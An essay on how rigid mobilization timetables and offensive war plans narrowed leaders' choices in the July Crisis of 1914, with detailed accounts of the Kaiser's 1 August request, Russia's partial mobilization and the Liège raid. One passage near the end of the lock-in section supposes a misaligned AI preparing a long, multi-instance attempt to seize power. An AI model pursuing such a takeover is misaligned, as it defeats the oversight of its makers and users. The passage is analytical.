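# Rigid war plans and the cult of the offensive in 1914, and whether an AI could be locked in the same way

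## What was mobilization, and what happened in July 1914?

The First World War grew out of the July Crisis, which lasted about five weeks. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. By 4 August Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain had all gone to war.

One long-standing explanation for the speed of the collapse is that the armies' war plans dragged governments into a war that diplomacy could have prevented. Each continental power had a detailed plan for calling up its soldiers and sending them by rail to the frontier, and these plans were hard to alter and slow to stop. Most of them also opened with an attack. Generals across Europe believed, despite the evidence of recent wars, that the attacker had the advantage, a belief scholars call the cult of the offensive. Other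 historians argue that the governments chose the war and only used the plans to carry it out. On either view, the plans laid down what the armies had to do once a government called on them, in what order, and how long it would take.

### How an army mobilized

In peacetime, the continental armies kept only part of their soldiers under arms. Young men served for two or three years as conscripts, then went home and stayed on the rolls as reservists. Mobilization brought the army to full strength for war. The state called up the reservists, equipped them, and moved the whole force by rail to where it would begin the campaign.

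On the afternoon of 30 July 1914, according to HistoryNet, government offices in St Petersburg telegraphed the order to mobilize across the Russian empire. Guards went out to railheads and bridges, locomotives came back from the Polish frontier, and railway companies threw civilian freight out of their boxcars to make room for soldiers.

According to *A Popular History of The Great War*, each reservist had a booklet that named the town where his regiment had its depot and the day he had to report there, from the first to the twelfth after the order was posted. It also guaranteed him a free train journey. At the depot he collected his uniform and weapon. Trains then carried the units, now at full strength, to assembly areas near the border, a stage soldiers called concentration, and from there the armies marched.

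In Germany the General Staff, the officers who wrote the war plans, renewed its mobilization orders every year for a "mobilization year" that ran from 1 April to 31 March. According to *Mobilization-3-Planning*, an account of the German system, each army corps then rewrote its own mobilization calendar to match, and a single staff officer had to do this alone because the calendar was top secret. Planners allowed one small farmhouse for a squad and about ten houses for a company. Medical officers inspected the wells. Stations along the line prepared food, water and coffee for the troops, and a military timetable replaced the civilian one for two weeks. The same account gives 20,800 trains of fifty cars each, timed to the minute, to carry 2.07 million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies in the first twenty days. That would be a train about every 83 seconds. Other histories count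 about 11,000 trains, so the figure needs some caution, but nobody could have improvised a movement of either size. If the staff moved one assembly area, it had to find new billets and rail connections there, and sometimes build a new railhead.

A government could mobilize all of its military districts or corps (a general mobilization) or only some of them (a partial mobilization). Austria-Hungary began with a partial mobilization, calling up eight of its sixteen corps for a war against Serbia, as Kronenbitter describes in *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)* (2016). Russia also had a stage short of mobilization, the "Period Preparatory to War", in which the army would prepare while diplomats still talked. Tsar Nicholas II had approved the rules for it in March 1913. According to Sergeev's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), the ministers of war, the navy and foreign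 affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable, then an extraordinary cabinet meeting examined their decision, and finally the tsar endorsed it.

Mobilization was an order a government gave to its own army, separate from a declaration of war, which changed its legal relation to another state. The Netherlands and Switzerland both mobilized in the summer of 1914 and stayed out of the war. Russian leaders insisted during the crisis that their early measures did not make war unavoidable. Germany was the exception among the great powers, because its plan called for troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège in the first days, before the rest of the army had assembled. German mobilization therefore left almost no time for the army to stand ready and wait.

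Very few people controlled either step. Hamilton and Herwig, in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* (2004), count five, eight or perhaps ten decision-makers in each of the great powers. In Germany the Kaiser could declare war with the approval of the Federal Council, the upper house. In France the decision formally belonged to the premier, the cabinet and the Chamber of Deputies, but in practice it was largely up to the president and the premier. In Britain a majority of the Cabinet had to agree.

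### How fast each power could move

By 1914, Russia expected to mobilize in far less than the forty days usually cited. The usual summary, which gives Germany and France about two weeks and Russia about forty days, reflects what German planners had assumed. Sergeev reports that the Russian General Staff calculated sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913. Only the additional troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan needed forty days to reach the front. The same calculations gave Germany twelve days and Austria-Hungary sixteen.

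These figures come from a staff office. Under the plan of 1912, the Russians meant to start their offensives before general mobilization had finished. Fifteen days was therefore roughly when Russia could begin to attack, with part of its army still on the way, and the longer figure was roughly when its most distant corps would arrive. The shorter figure mattered more to a neighbour preparing for an attack.

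Railways explain much of the change. Russia had laid seven main lines to its western borders by 1914. Rauchensteiner, in *THE FIRST WORLD WAR*, compares the 153 trains Austria-Hungary could run to its deployment zones with the 260 or more Russia could run daily. Austro-Hungarian railway experts expected their army to fall further and further behind from the fifteenth day onwards.

### Two alliances and their war plans

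Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, though Italy stayed neutral in 1914. France, Russia and Britain formed the opposing Entente. Under a military convention of 1892, France and Russia would both start concentrating their forces if the Triple Alliance countries mobilized; Russia promised at least 700,000 to 800,000 men and France 1,300,000. Britain was on friendly terms with both but had given neither a firm promise to fight. No great power was bound to Serbia by a comparable treaty, but Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples. A war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia could thus bring in Russia, which would bring in Germany, and a German war with Russia would bring in France.

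The German plan made that last step close to certain. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could not be strong against both. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until shortly after he wrote the plan in December 1905, reasoned that only France was compact enough for a quick victory, while Russia would be slow to assemble. Germany should therefore throw nearly everything at France first. Since a belt of French fortresses blocked the common border, the army would go around it through Belgium and the Netherlands, both of them neutral. Stein, in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), gives the timetable: the Germans would destroy the French army southwest of Paris around forty days after mobilizing, then take the trains east. (These forty days are the time allotted for beating France. They happen to match the popular figure for Russia's mobilization, and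 the two are easily confused.)

Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, removed the Netherlands from the invasion route so that Germany could still trade through Dutch ports under a blockade. This left a narrower corridor through Belgium, so the army had to seize Liège early. In 1913 he also dropped the alternative plan for sending the main army east. From then on Germany had no prepared way of fighting Russia without attacking France first, and seven of its eight armies would go west whatever the cause of the war. The historian Terence Zuber has denied that a "Schlieffen Plan" ever existed as a fixed war plan, but as Stein notes, much of the profession has rejected his reading. The plan's weakness is less disputed. Schlieffen wrote when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled the Russian army, and nobody ever worked out the eastern half. From about 1910 German intelligence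 could see that Russian mobilization was getting faster.

Austria-Hungary had to plan for war with Serbia, with Russia, or with both at once. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, divided the field army of some 48 infantry divisions into three groups. Eight divisions would face Serbia and Montenegro, and at least 28 would go against Russia or Italy. The plan's flexibility depended on the remainder, B-Group, a reserve that could go either south or northeast. Conrad had also agreed to attack the Russians early and hold them while his ally Germany dealt with France.

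The Russian plan had two versions. Under Version A, which applied if Germany turned against France, four armies would attack Austria-Hungary and two would invade East Prussia. Version G, which applied if Germany turned east, moved one of the four armies to the German front. Russian planners correctly thought Germany was less likely to turn east. Both versions included an attack on East Prussia, so Russia too had no plan for waiting behind its frontier.

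The French General Staff prepared Plan XVII in 1913. According to *1914 French mobilization*, the plan provided for calling up the men, concentrating them on the borders, forming them into several armies and directing those armies towards their first offensives. The process took seventeen days, from 2 to 18 August 1914. Britain had a small professional army. Its staff had a scheme, known as "WF", for mobilizing an Expeditionary Force and concentrating it in France, but the Cabinet remained free not to use it. *A fruitful collaboration*, a study of the railway side of the scheme, notes that later historians praised its efficiency.

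### From Sarajevo to general war

For nearly four weeks after the assassination, the crisis mainly involved Vienna and Berlin. Leading figures in Vienna had long wanted to confront Serbia, whose nationalists hoped to unite the South Slavs at Austria-Hungary's expense. Conrad asked for mobilization the day after the assassination, but the foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, first wanted to know where Germany stood. On 5 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II gave what became known as the "blank cheque", a promise that Germany would stand by its ally even if that meant war with Russia.

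Two days later the Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed, against the objections of the Hungarian prime minister, to send Serbia demands so harsh that it would refuse them. They then waited more than two weeks, for reasons Mombauer explains in *July Crisis 1914* (2018). Many soldiers were on harvest leave, and calling them back would have alarmed the other powers and endangered the crop. The French president was also about to visit St Petersburg, and Vienna did not want France and Russia to discuss the ultimatum face to face. So the Austro-Hungarian envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at six in the evening on 23 July, when the president's ship was leaving Russia. The other governments then had to react, and the military measures began.

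| Date (1914) | Diplomacy and declarations | Military measures |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Princip kills Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo | |
| 5 July | Germany gives Austria-Hungary the "blank cheque" | |
| 7 July | Austro-Hungarian ministers agree to provoke a war with Serbia by an ultimatum | |
| 14 July | The ministers settle its terms and the date of delivery | |
| 20–23 July | French leaders visit St Petersburg | |
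| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia forty-eight hours to accept | |
| 24 July | Russian ministers decide to ask Vienna for an extension | They seek permission to mobilize if need be |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts almost all the demands; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations | Austria-Hungary orders partial mobilization against Serbia |
| 26 July | Britain proposes a conference | Russia begins its Period Preparatory to War |
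| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | |
| 29 July | | Austria-Hungary bombards Belgrade; Russia orders partial mobilization |
| 30 July | | Russia orders general mobilization |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop within twelve hours | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization; Germany proclaims a state of imminent danger of war |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia | Germany and France order general mobilization |
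| 2 August | Germany demands free passage through Belgium | German troops enter Luxembourg |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | |
| 4 August | Britain declares war on Germany | German troops invade Belgium |
| 6 August | Austria-Hungary declares war on Russia | |

Accounts differ on two of these dates. Some put the invasion of Belgium on 3 August. Mombauer describes the Russian measures of 26 July as a partial mobilization, whereas the Western Front Association's *The July crisis, 1914* says that Russia started the preparatory period at once and decided only that it would mobilize part of the army under certain conditions. The table follows the second usage and dates the order for partial mobilization to 29 July. The choice affects how early Russia appears to have begun moving towards war.

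The four continental great powers all ordered general mobilization within about two days, between the afternoon of 30 July and the afternoon of 1 August. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel had started the crisis, declared war on Russia five days after Germany did. Two rulers tried to scale down their plans at the last minute. The tsar held to a partial mobilization, and the Kaiser asked on 1 August for the army to march only east.

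### Routines, first strikes and lock-in

The mobilization calendar was an organizational routine, a standard procedure that an organization follows instead of deciding afresh each time. Routines let hundreds of thousands of people act together without waiting for instructions, and an army of that size could not have moved without them. But an army that relied on routines could do quickly only what it had rehearsed, and anything else required a new calendar.

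A government might strike first for either of two reasons. It starts a preemptive war because it thinks it will gain an advantage by moving first, for example when the enemy is about to attack and whichever side gets its trains running earlier will win the opening battles. It starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it over a period of years. Preemption depends heavily on mobilization speeds because the timing is a matter of days, but even a government with perfectly flexible plans could be drawn to preventive war.

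There is plenty of evidence for preventive thinking in 1914. The German General Staff calculated that Russia would be too strong to beat by 1917 at the latest, and in December 1912 Moltke had said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". Berchtold told his colleagues on 7 July that they should get ahead of their foes by a timely reckoning with Serbia. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), disagree about how widely the term applies. The historian Marc Trachtenberg finds similar reasoning in Russia and France. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that those two countries mobilized only because they thought war was days away, which is closer to preemption.

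An actor is locked in when it carries on with a plan that it would not choose if it could choose again without penalty. A general who kept to the attack on France in August 1914 because he still thought it the best course may have been stubborn or mistaken, but he was not locked in. An actor's freedom to change course depends on the plan's stopping points, the stages at which the actor can halt or change the plan without too great a penalty. Russia's preparatory period was meant to be a stopping point, and the German plan had very few after the order to mobilize.

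An AI system might one day face a similar problem. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, was considering an attempt to seize power, and the attempt needed long preparation, with many parts that had to come together on time. Whether its preparations would trap it into going ahead when it would rather wait or give up depends largely on how the system is built. An agent is an AI model that takes actions in pursuit of a task, usually over many steps. It works inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a sequence of work. Each running copy of the model, with its own working context, is an instance. None of these arrangements guarantees a unified planner, meaning a single decision-maker with all the relevant knowledge and one set of goals. No general staff of 1914 came close to being one. The Austro-Hungarian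 staff had 669 officers in 1911, and German army commanders learned their deployment orders from sealed envelopes. An AI that was a unified planner might drop a bad plan as soon as the facts changed, but one made up of thousands of instances, each working on its own piece through its own scaffold, could have more in common with the officers who kept the mobilization calendars.

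## How did war plans narrow the choices of the leaders?

Three times between 24 July and 1 August 1914, a ruler or minister wanted a smaller military move than the one the armies had prepared, or a different one. The Russian foreign minister wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. The Kaiser wanted Austria-Hungary to occupy Belgrade and stop there, and four days later he wanted to fight Russia while leaving France alone. None of these moves happened as proposed. The generals mixed claims about railways with claims about strategy when they objected. These claims should be judged separately, because a general who is right that an attack is unwise may still be wrong that the trains cannot be redirected.

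### The Kaiser's request of 1 August

At about 5 p.m. on 1 August, Wilhelm II signed the order for general mobilization, and Moltke left the palace. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. He had understood from the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would stay neutral and keep France neutral too. The Kaiser called Moltke back and told him the whole army could now march east.

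Moltke refused to send the army east. Chicago Boyz (2018), a blog that reproduces the scene from Barbara Tuchman's history of the war's first month, quotes his answer as "it cannot be done". He said the arrangements had taken a year of intricate labour and nobody could alter them once they were settled. This reply comes from Moltke's own recollections, which he wrote down later in 1914. Tuchman adds her own image of him picturing 11,000 trains, timed to pass set points every ten minutes, tangled in ruins. In HistoryNet's version, he also warned that the army would reach the east as a mob of armed men without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the victor of 1866 and 1870, would have given him a different answer.

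Moltke's alarm was partly due to the scale of the rail movement. With a train every ten minutes, one line carries 144 trains a day, or about 2,000 in the two weeks of the military timetable. Eleven thousand trains needed at least six such lines working day and night, and a train that missed its slot could hold up everything behind it. Ham's *War by train timetable* gives 10,000 trains for France and 1,000 for Britain, alongside a higher count for Germany, so a French minister who wanted to redirect his army would also have had a large railway problem.

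The refusal should not have surprised the Kaiser, who had known the outline of the plan for five years. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, he remarked that Germany would have to mobilize and fight on two fronts, and that to march on Moscow it must first take Paris (Mombauer, in Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, *The Schlieffen Plan*, 2014).

After an angry exchange, the two men settled on a compromise. The army would complete its deployment in the west, and Moltke would then send strong forces east. But the 16th Division, based at Trier, was about to enter neutral Luxembourg to secure the railways there. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, objected that this would threaten France and wreck the British offer. Moltke said the army needed those lines. The Kaiser told him to use others and, without consulting him, had an aide telegraph Trier to halt the division. A small party had already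 crossed the border, and a second group drove after it to bring it back. When Moltke's officers brought him the written order confirming the halt, he refused to sign it.

The Kaiser also telegraphed King George V. According to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, he said that "technical reasons" prevented him from cancelling mobilization, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality with its fleet and army. He added that he hoped France would not become nervous. France had ordered its own mobilization at about four that afternoon. Late in the evening the king replied that there must have been a misunderstanding, since Grey had made no such offer. The Kaiser sent for Moltke again and told him to do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

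Moltke thus dissuaded the Kaiser from turning the army east, but could not prevent him from halting the advance into Luxembourg for a few hours. A telegram was enough to stop one division at the frontier. Turning seven armies around was a much larger request, and the Kaiser gave it up that evening on Moltke's word alone.

### Could the trains have gone east?

Accounts conflict on whether the General Staff still had a plan for the east in 1914. HistoryNet claims that the staff had prepared an eastern attack as carefully as the western one, and that Moltke did not tell the Kaiser. It adds that the railway planners held yearly exercises in rerouting trains around interruptions and in response to changed strategic situations. The deployment plans in the volume edited by Ehlert and colleagues largely resolve the conflict over the eastern plan, showing that HistoryNet's description fits 1912 but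 not 1914.

In 1912 the German General Staff had a full eastern plan, very close to what the Kaiser asked for two years later. Four armies would assemble between Thorn and Tilsit and attack the Russian line along the Narew, Bobr and Niemen rivers, while three armies covered the west. The planners assumed that France would be neutral at first, and they told commanders to avoid anything the French could take for a threat. Most of the western troops would wait in their garrisons, with trains ready, until the direction of a French attack became clear.

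The eastern plan was slow, however. The planners expected it to overstrain the railways. They expected one of the four armies to be ready to advance only on the 23rd day of mobilization, and parts of another to arrive late.

For the mobilization year 1913–14, the German staff recorded that it had prepared only one deployment, with the main force in the west. The eastern scheme survived only as a study. The schedule for 1914–15, in force on 1 August, again provided for a single deployment. According to that schedule, Germany could mobilize only its entire force, because the preparations of all the army corps interlocked. A study might have shown Moltke where to send the armies, but the corps relied on mobilization calendars that they rewrote every spring, and by August 1914 those calendars had been based on the western deployment for more than a year.

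These texts are excerpts that researchers copied in the 1920s or early 1930s for the Reichsarchiv, the German state archive. The originals burned with the army archive at Potsdam in 1945. The Reichsarchiv had an interest in the question of war guilt and kept awkward documents from the public. But the excerpts deserve trust on the single western deployment, because the archive never published them and because an archive trying to protect Germany's reputation would hardly have invented a plan that could be carried out only by attacking France.

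Moltke dropped the eastern plan because he thought that France and Russia would mobilize together whatever the cause of the war, and that a plan that assumed a passive France would therefore never be needed. Georg von Waldersee, a senior officer who helped draw up the deployment, later said that working on one plan had avoided "half measures". The staff wrote in the 1914–15 schedule that if Russia alone declared war, German diplomats would have to force France to make a final decision. The German government did this on 31 July, when it gave France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral in a Russo-German war.

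The same schedules show that the staff could prepare alternatives when it expected to want them. If Russia stayed out, the Eighth Army, the only army meant for the east, could go west on transport the staff had already arranged. If the French attacked early in Lorraine, the Bavarian corps had a second list of stations at which to leave their trains. The staff could therefore reinforce the west or shift troops within it, but it had no plan for sending the main force east. That option was missing because of a decision Moltke made in April 1913, sixteen months before he told the Kaiser that no such option existed.

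General Hermann von Staab, a railway expert, disputed Moltke's claim that the army could not be moved east. According to Chicago Boyz, he learned of the exchange only after the war, and in 1925 he published a book of tables and charts to show that Germany could have moved four armies east. By his timetable, as Tuchman reports it, the four armies would have been in place by 15 August if given notice on 1 August, leaving three in the west, the same split as in the 1912 plan.

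Staab knew the subject, but his evidence has weaknesses. Wilhelm Groener was in charge of the field railways by August 1914, so Staab was judging another officer's timetable, although popular accounts say he was the man who would have had to redirect the trains. He could take years over a question that Moltke had to answer in one evening, and he had a professional reputation to defend, since Moltke's refusal implied that the railway staff could not cope. His date of 15 August, the fourteenth day of mobilization, also looks optimistic. The planners of 1912, who had months to prepare, had allowed one of their eastern armies until the 23rd. Staab may have counted only to the day the trains arrived, while the planners counted to the day the troops would be fit to march.

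Belgium did improvise a change of plan that week. King Albert had still not chosen a defence plan on 31 July. During the mobilization he decided to hold the line of the river Meuse, as the deputy chief of his General Staff favoured. Luc de Vos recounts in the same volume that nobody had prepared the railway transport for this. The Belgian field army had only 117,000 men, in six infantry divisions and one cavalry division, and the distances were short. Even so, it ended up with one division at Liège, one at Namur and the other four well behind the river. The German army had far better railway officers, but it would have had to redirect many times as many men.

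Trains could be redirected once the first movement was over. In late August Moltke took two corps out of Belgium and sent them by rail to East Prussia, so the compromise he had offered the Kaiser, to finish deploying in the west and then move troops east, was practicable. This suggests that he had no good grounds for saying that nothing could be altered, though he was probably right that an army turned around on the evening of 1 August would have arrived late, in the wrong order and short of supplies. According to HistoryNet, he did not ask Staab whether a change was possible.

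Moltke also had an objection that better timetables would not have removed. With the army in the east, western Germany's only protection against a mobilizing France would have been a promise from London. *Railroads During Mobilization*, an account of the German railway preparations, holds that the alliances made a war confined to the east impossible anyway. If so, the Kaiser did not lose a real option on 1 August. But Moltke presented his answer as a fact about trains, and whether the war could have been confined to the east is a judgement about French and British policy.

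### Russia's partial mobilization

The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had a similar argument with the Russian army a week earlier. On 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, he proposed mobilizing only the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan, to warn Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. He left out the Warsaw district because it bordered both countries. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the General Staff for only a few months, agreed without realizing that the army had no plan for a partial mobilization.

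Two of his subordinates objected. General Sergei Dobrorolski, who ran the mobilization section, did so at once, and the quartermaster-general, Yuri Danilov, joined him after returning from the Caucasus. Both versions of the Russian plan, A and G, sent armies against Germany and Austria-Hungary together, and neither could be limited to Austria-Hungary, as Sazonov wanted, for three practical reasons. First, some of the troops meant to attack Austria-Hungary were to assemble in the Warsaw district, so leaving that district out would weaken the front he wanted to strengthen. Second, units drew reservists from outside their own districts, so men called up for a partial mobilization would not be at their depots when the army needed them for a general one. Third, the trains that carried a partial mobilization south would be out of place if a general one followed.

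The Russian officers argued that a partial mobilization would give Russia a smaller army and also make a later general mobilization harder. If Germany entered the war, Russia would have to mobilize fully using a railway system and a reserve list that the partial mobilization had already disrupted. They therefore preferred no mobilization at all to a partial one.

Sazonov's idea of a partial mobilization had some diplomatic support at first. On 27 July the German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the British and French ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia did so only against Austria-Hungary. Two days later Germany's stance had hardened. In a letter to the chancellor dated 29 July, *Intervention der Armee anlässlich der Julikrise*, Moltke (1914) argued that Germany would mobilize once a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia became unavoidable. He wrote that Germany's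 situation was worsening daily, because the further its neighbours' preparations went, the sooner they could finish mobilizing. He asked to be told as soon as possible whether Russia and France were prepared to risk war. On the same day Bethmann Hollweg warned St Petersburg that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilize. Sazonov concluded that a partial mobilization would not keep Germany out, and he sided with the soldiers.

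By then the staff had two decrees ready, one for partial mobilization and one for general. On the evening of 29 July Dobrorolski took the general order, signed by the tsar and the responsible ministers, to the central telegraph office. The clerks had cleared the lines and were about to send it when Yanushkevich telephoned to tell Dobrorolski to wait. The tsar had received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser and changed his mind. Around midnight the office sent out the partial order instead. On the afternoon of the 30th Sazonov spent about an hour persuading the tsar to return to general mobilization, and that evening Dobrorolski sent the general order.

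Dobrorolski later gave one of the best-known descriptions of mobilization as clockwork. He wrote that the staff works out the whole plan in advance and in detail. Once the government has chosen the moment, someone only has to press a button and the entire state starts working with the precision of a clock. After that there is no going back, and war follows mechanically. But the evening he went to the telegraph office, a telephone call stopped the general order a few minutes before it went out. His description fits only what happened after the telegrams had gone, and even then it exaggerates, because a Russian army could mobilize and wait behind its frontier, which the German plan did not allow a German army to do.

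Russia's partial mobilization did no visible damage of the kind the officers had feared, but it lasted less than a day before the switch to a general one. Russia still invaded East Prussia on 17 August, though a week of trains running south might have done some harm. Events in November 1912, during the First Balkan War, are more awkward for the officers. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, proposed to mobilize the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district against Austria-Hungary, and civilian ministers talked the tsar out of it. The head of the army had therefore thought a partial mobilization workable less than two years before the 1914 crisis, but nobody had prepared one since. As in Berlin, the minister who wanted a limited move in the crisis needed a plan that the soldiers had already worked out.

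### The halt in Belgrade

On the morning of 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the Austrian ultimatum and decided that it removed every reason for war. He still wanted Austria-Hungary to have a guarantee that Serbia would keep its word, and some satisfaction for its army, so he proposed that Austrian troops occupy Belgrade while the powers negotiated. Grey made a similar suggestion the next day.

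Conrad's army had no plan for taking Belgrade and stopping there, although the city stood on the frontier, across the Sava and the Danube from Austro-Hungarian territory, and the Serbian government had already left for the interior. He meant to destroy the Serbian army, and his main attack would come from Bosnia in the west, across the Drina. The troops on the Danube opposite Belgrade were there mainly to distract the Serbs. Partial mobilization began on 28 July, and Conrad did not expect to be ready to attack until about 12 August. Austrian guns and river gunboats could shell Belgrade on the night of 28 July, but no force was ready to cross a wide river and hold the capital.

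The Austro-Hungarian staff could probably have planned a crossing to Belgrade within a week or two, since the city was close and the Serbs had few men there, but nobody in Vienna wanted to. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on the morning of 28 July, some hours before Berlin passed on the proposal to halt in Belgrade. Bethmann Hollweg also told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back. Berchtold put off his answer, and on 31 July the Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed that a halt in Belgrade would leave Serbia's army intact and solve nothing. The lack of a plan gave them a good excuse, and it meant that nobody could offer them a quick success that might have changed their minds. Austrian troops first entered Belgrade on 2 December and lost it again within two weeks.

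An earlier delay, caused by harvest leave, had already made a limited strike less likely. Conrad had himself introduced the leave, which sent soldiers home to their farms each summer. When he asked in early July how soon the army could move, he found that men from several corps would be away until about the 25th. He cancelled further leave but let those already at home stay. In the first days after the assassination, much of Europe sympathized with Vienna, and other governments might have tolerated a swift punishment of Serbia. By the end of July that sympathy had faded. The leave was a minor routine with no strategic purpose, and the army could have suspended it in June with almost no harm if anyone had foreseen the need.

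Conrad soon met the same kind of refusal from his own railway specialists that Moltke had given the Kaiser. When Russia mobilized, he wanted B-Group, the reserve that could go either south or northeast, to turn around and go to Galicia to face the Russians. Its trains were already running towards Serbia. The officers of his railway bureau told him that to avoid chaos, the troops would have to travel to the Danube, get out, and board new trains for the north later. The first of them left for the north only after the middle of August. Conrad had deliberately built the choice between the two fronts into his plan, but he lost it once the trains had started, several days before he knew which enemy he would be fighting.

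### Liège

On the evening of 1 August the Kaiser offered King George a fallback in which Germany would mobilize in the west but not attack. France or Russia could conceivably have paused like this, but Germany could do so for only about three days, because its war plan required an early attack on Liège.

When Moltke removed the Netherlands from the invasion route, the two armies on the German right wing had to pass between the Dutch border and the hills of the Ardennes. Mombauer puts them at some 600,000 men, with their horses, guns and supplies, crossing a strip only a few kilometres wide. The political scientist Jack Levy gives a higher figure of over 840,000 men, routed through Aachen. The strip's roads and railways ran through Liège, a city guarded by a ring of forts. If the Belgians held the forts, or had time to blow up the bridges and tunnels, the right wing would stall there and lose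 some of the forty days allotted for beating France. The staff planned to seize the city before the Belgians could man the gaps between the forts.

The raid on Liège had to begin long before most of the army had assembled. According to the deployment plans that Ehlert and colleagues print, an officer would carry the order by hand to the general commanding X Corps in Hanover as soon as serious political tension arose, and from then on the general could not leave the city. In the 1913–14 version, five brigades would attack during the night between the fourth and fifth days of mobilization. If they failed, three divisions would try again on about the tenth day. If Liège still held on the twelfth, the First Army would march through Dutch territory after all, though the 1914–15 orders required an explicit command from headquarters for this last step.

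So the planners had thought carefully about what to do if the forts held out, but they had provided no comparable point at which the army would wait for diplomats. The plan gave the Belgian government until six in the evening of the second day to decide whether to let the army through, and the staff ruled out any delay in its answer. The army would not have paused even if Belgium had agreed, because the same troops would then have occupied Liège peacefully. In the event, Germany delivered its ultimatum on the evening of 2 August and gave Belgium twelve hours to answer. Troops crossed the frontier on the 4th and attacked the forts on the night of the 5th. They entered the city on the 7th, and the last forts fell on the 16th, after Germany had brought up by rail siege guns that the Belgians had thought too heavy to move so far.

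The need for speed came from the decision to attack France through a narrow gap, which in turn came from the general staffs' shared belief in the offensive. Moltke's decision to spare the Netherlands was sensible in itself, but it removed the few days in which Germany might have mobilized and then waited before attacking. Stein judges that the early attack left even less room for diplomacy. Mombauer goes further, arguing that the early marches into Luxembourg and towards Liège made a last-minute negotiated settlement impossible, and that the military leaders did not necessarily regret this.

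The civilians knew part of this, including the plan to invade Belgium. Moltke told the chancellor in writing in December 1912 that an offensive against France would mean violating Belgian neutrality. The 1914–15 schedule called for oral arrangements with the chancellor and the Foreign Office about the demands on Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Moltke drafted the Belgian ultimatum himself on 26 July and passed it to the Foreign Office. Stein concludes from the wider record that the political leaders had explicitly approved the army's planning and so voluntarily submitted to its authority.

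By the usual account, Bethmann Hollweg did not learn the date of the raid on Liège until 31 July, and neither the Kaiser nor Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, knew that the army had to attack within days of mobilizing. Secrecy had a military purpose, since a warning to Brussels would have ruined the surprise. But because Bethmann Hollweg knew only about the march through Belgium, he could suppose that it would come at the end of mobilization, after two weeks in which he might still negotiate. Throughout the last week of July, he weighed the order to mobilize without knowing that it would commit Germany to attacking Liège within days.

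No institution combined the two kinds of knowledge. Stein points out that the emperor alone was responsible for coordinating military and political policy, and the task overwhelmed him. The General Staff's schedule for 1914–15 did include a meeting between its chief and the chancellor, the Foreign Office, the War Ministry, the Military Cabinet and the Admiralty Staff. They were to work out who Germany's enemies would probably be and what its allies and the neutral powers would do. But by then the railways would be ready to carry seven of the eight armies west, whatever the meeting decided.

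## Why did armies plan to attack, and how did that make war more likely?

Germany had only days between mobilizing and fighting because its war plan opened with an attack on Belgium. An army that plans to defend its own frontier has less reason to hurry, because it can man its forts and trenches and wait while the diplomats talk. But in 1914 every continental great power planned to attack within about three weeks of mobilizing, even though the rifles, machine guns and artillery of the time gave a large advantage to soldiers who stayed under cover.

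*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, makes the fullest case that this preference for attack helped cause the war. Van Evera argues that one mistaken belief lay behind much of what historians list as separate causes, including German expansionism, the tight alliances and the rigid mobilization plans.

### What soldiers and civilians believed

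Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared in 1912 that his army no longer knew any law but the offensive. In his memoirs, he called this attitude a rather unreasoning cult. Schlieffen and Moltke both wrote that attack was the best defence. The British general R. C. B. Haking thought the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Some Belgian officers even wanted their small army to attack so that Belgium's neighbours would not ignore it.

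Civilians shared many of these beliefs. Bethmann Hollweg expected a "brief storm", and the French parliamentarian Émile Driant predicted that the first great battle would decide the whole war. Many Germans also thought that smaller states would join the stronger side rather than unite against it, which would make conquest even easier. Moltke warned the Belgians in 1913 that small countries should side with the strong, and on 3 August 1914, the day before his troops crossed the frontier, he still hoped to reach an understanding with them.

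Some of Van Evera's German quotations come from *Conquest and Kultur*, which the United States government printed in 1917, and *501 Gems of German Thought*, which appeared in London in 1916. These collections are doubtful evidence because their compilers wanted the most warlike lines they could find. Van Evera concedes that the calls for expansion came mostly from the hawkish end of German politics, and some German generals privately expected a long war. The war plans, which all opened with an attack, are better evidence than the speeches because the staffs kept them secret and had no audience to impress.

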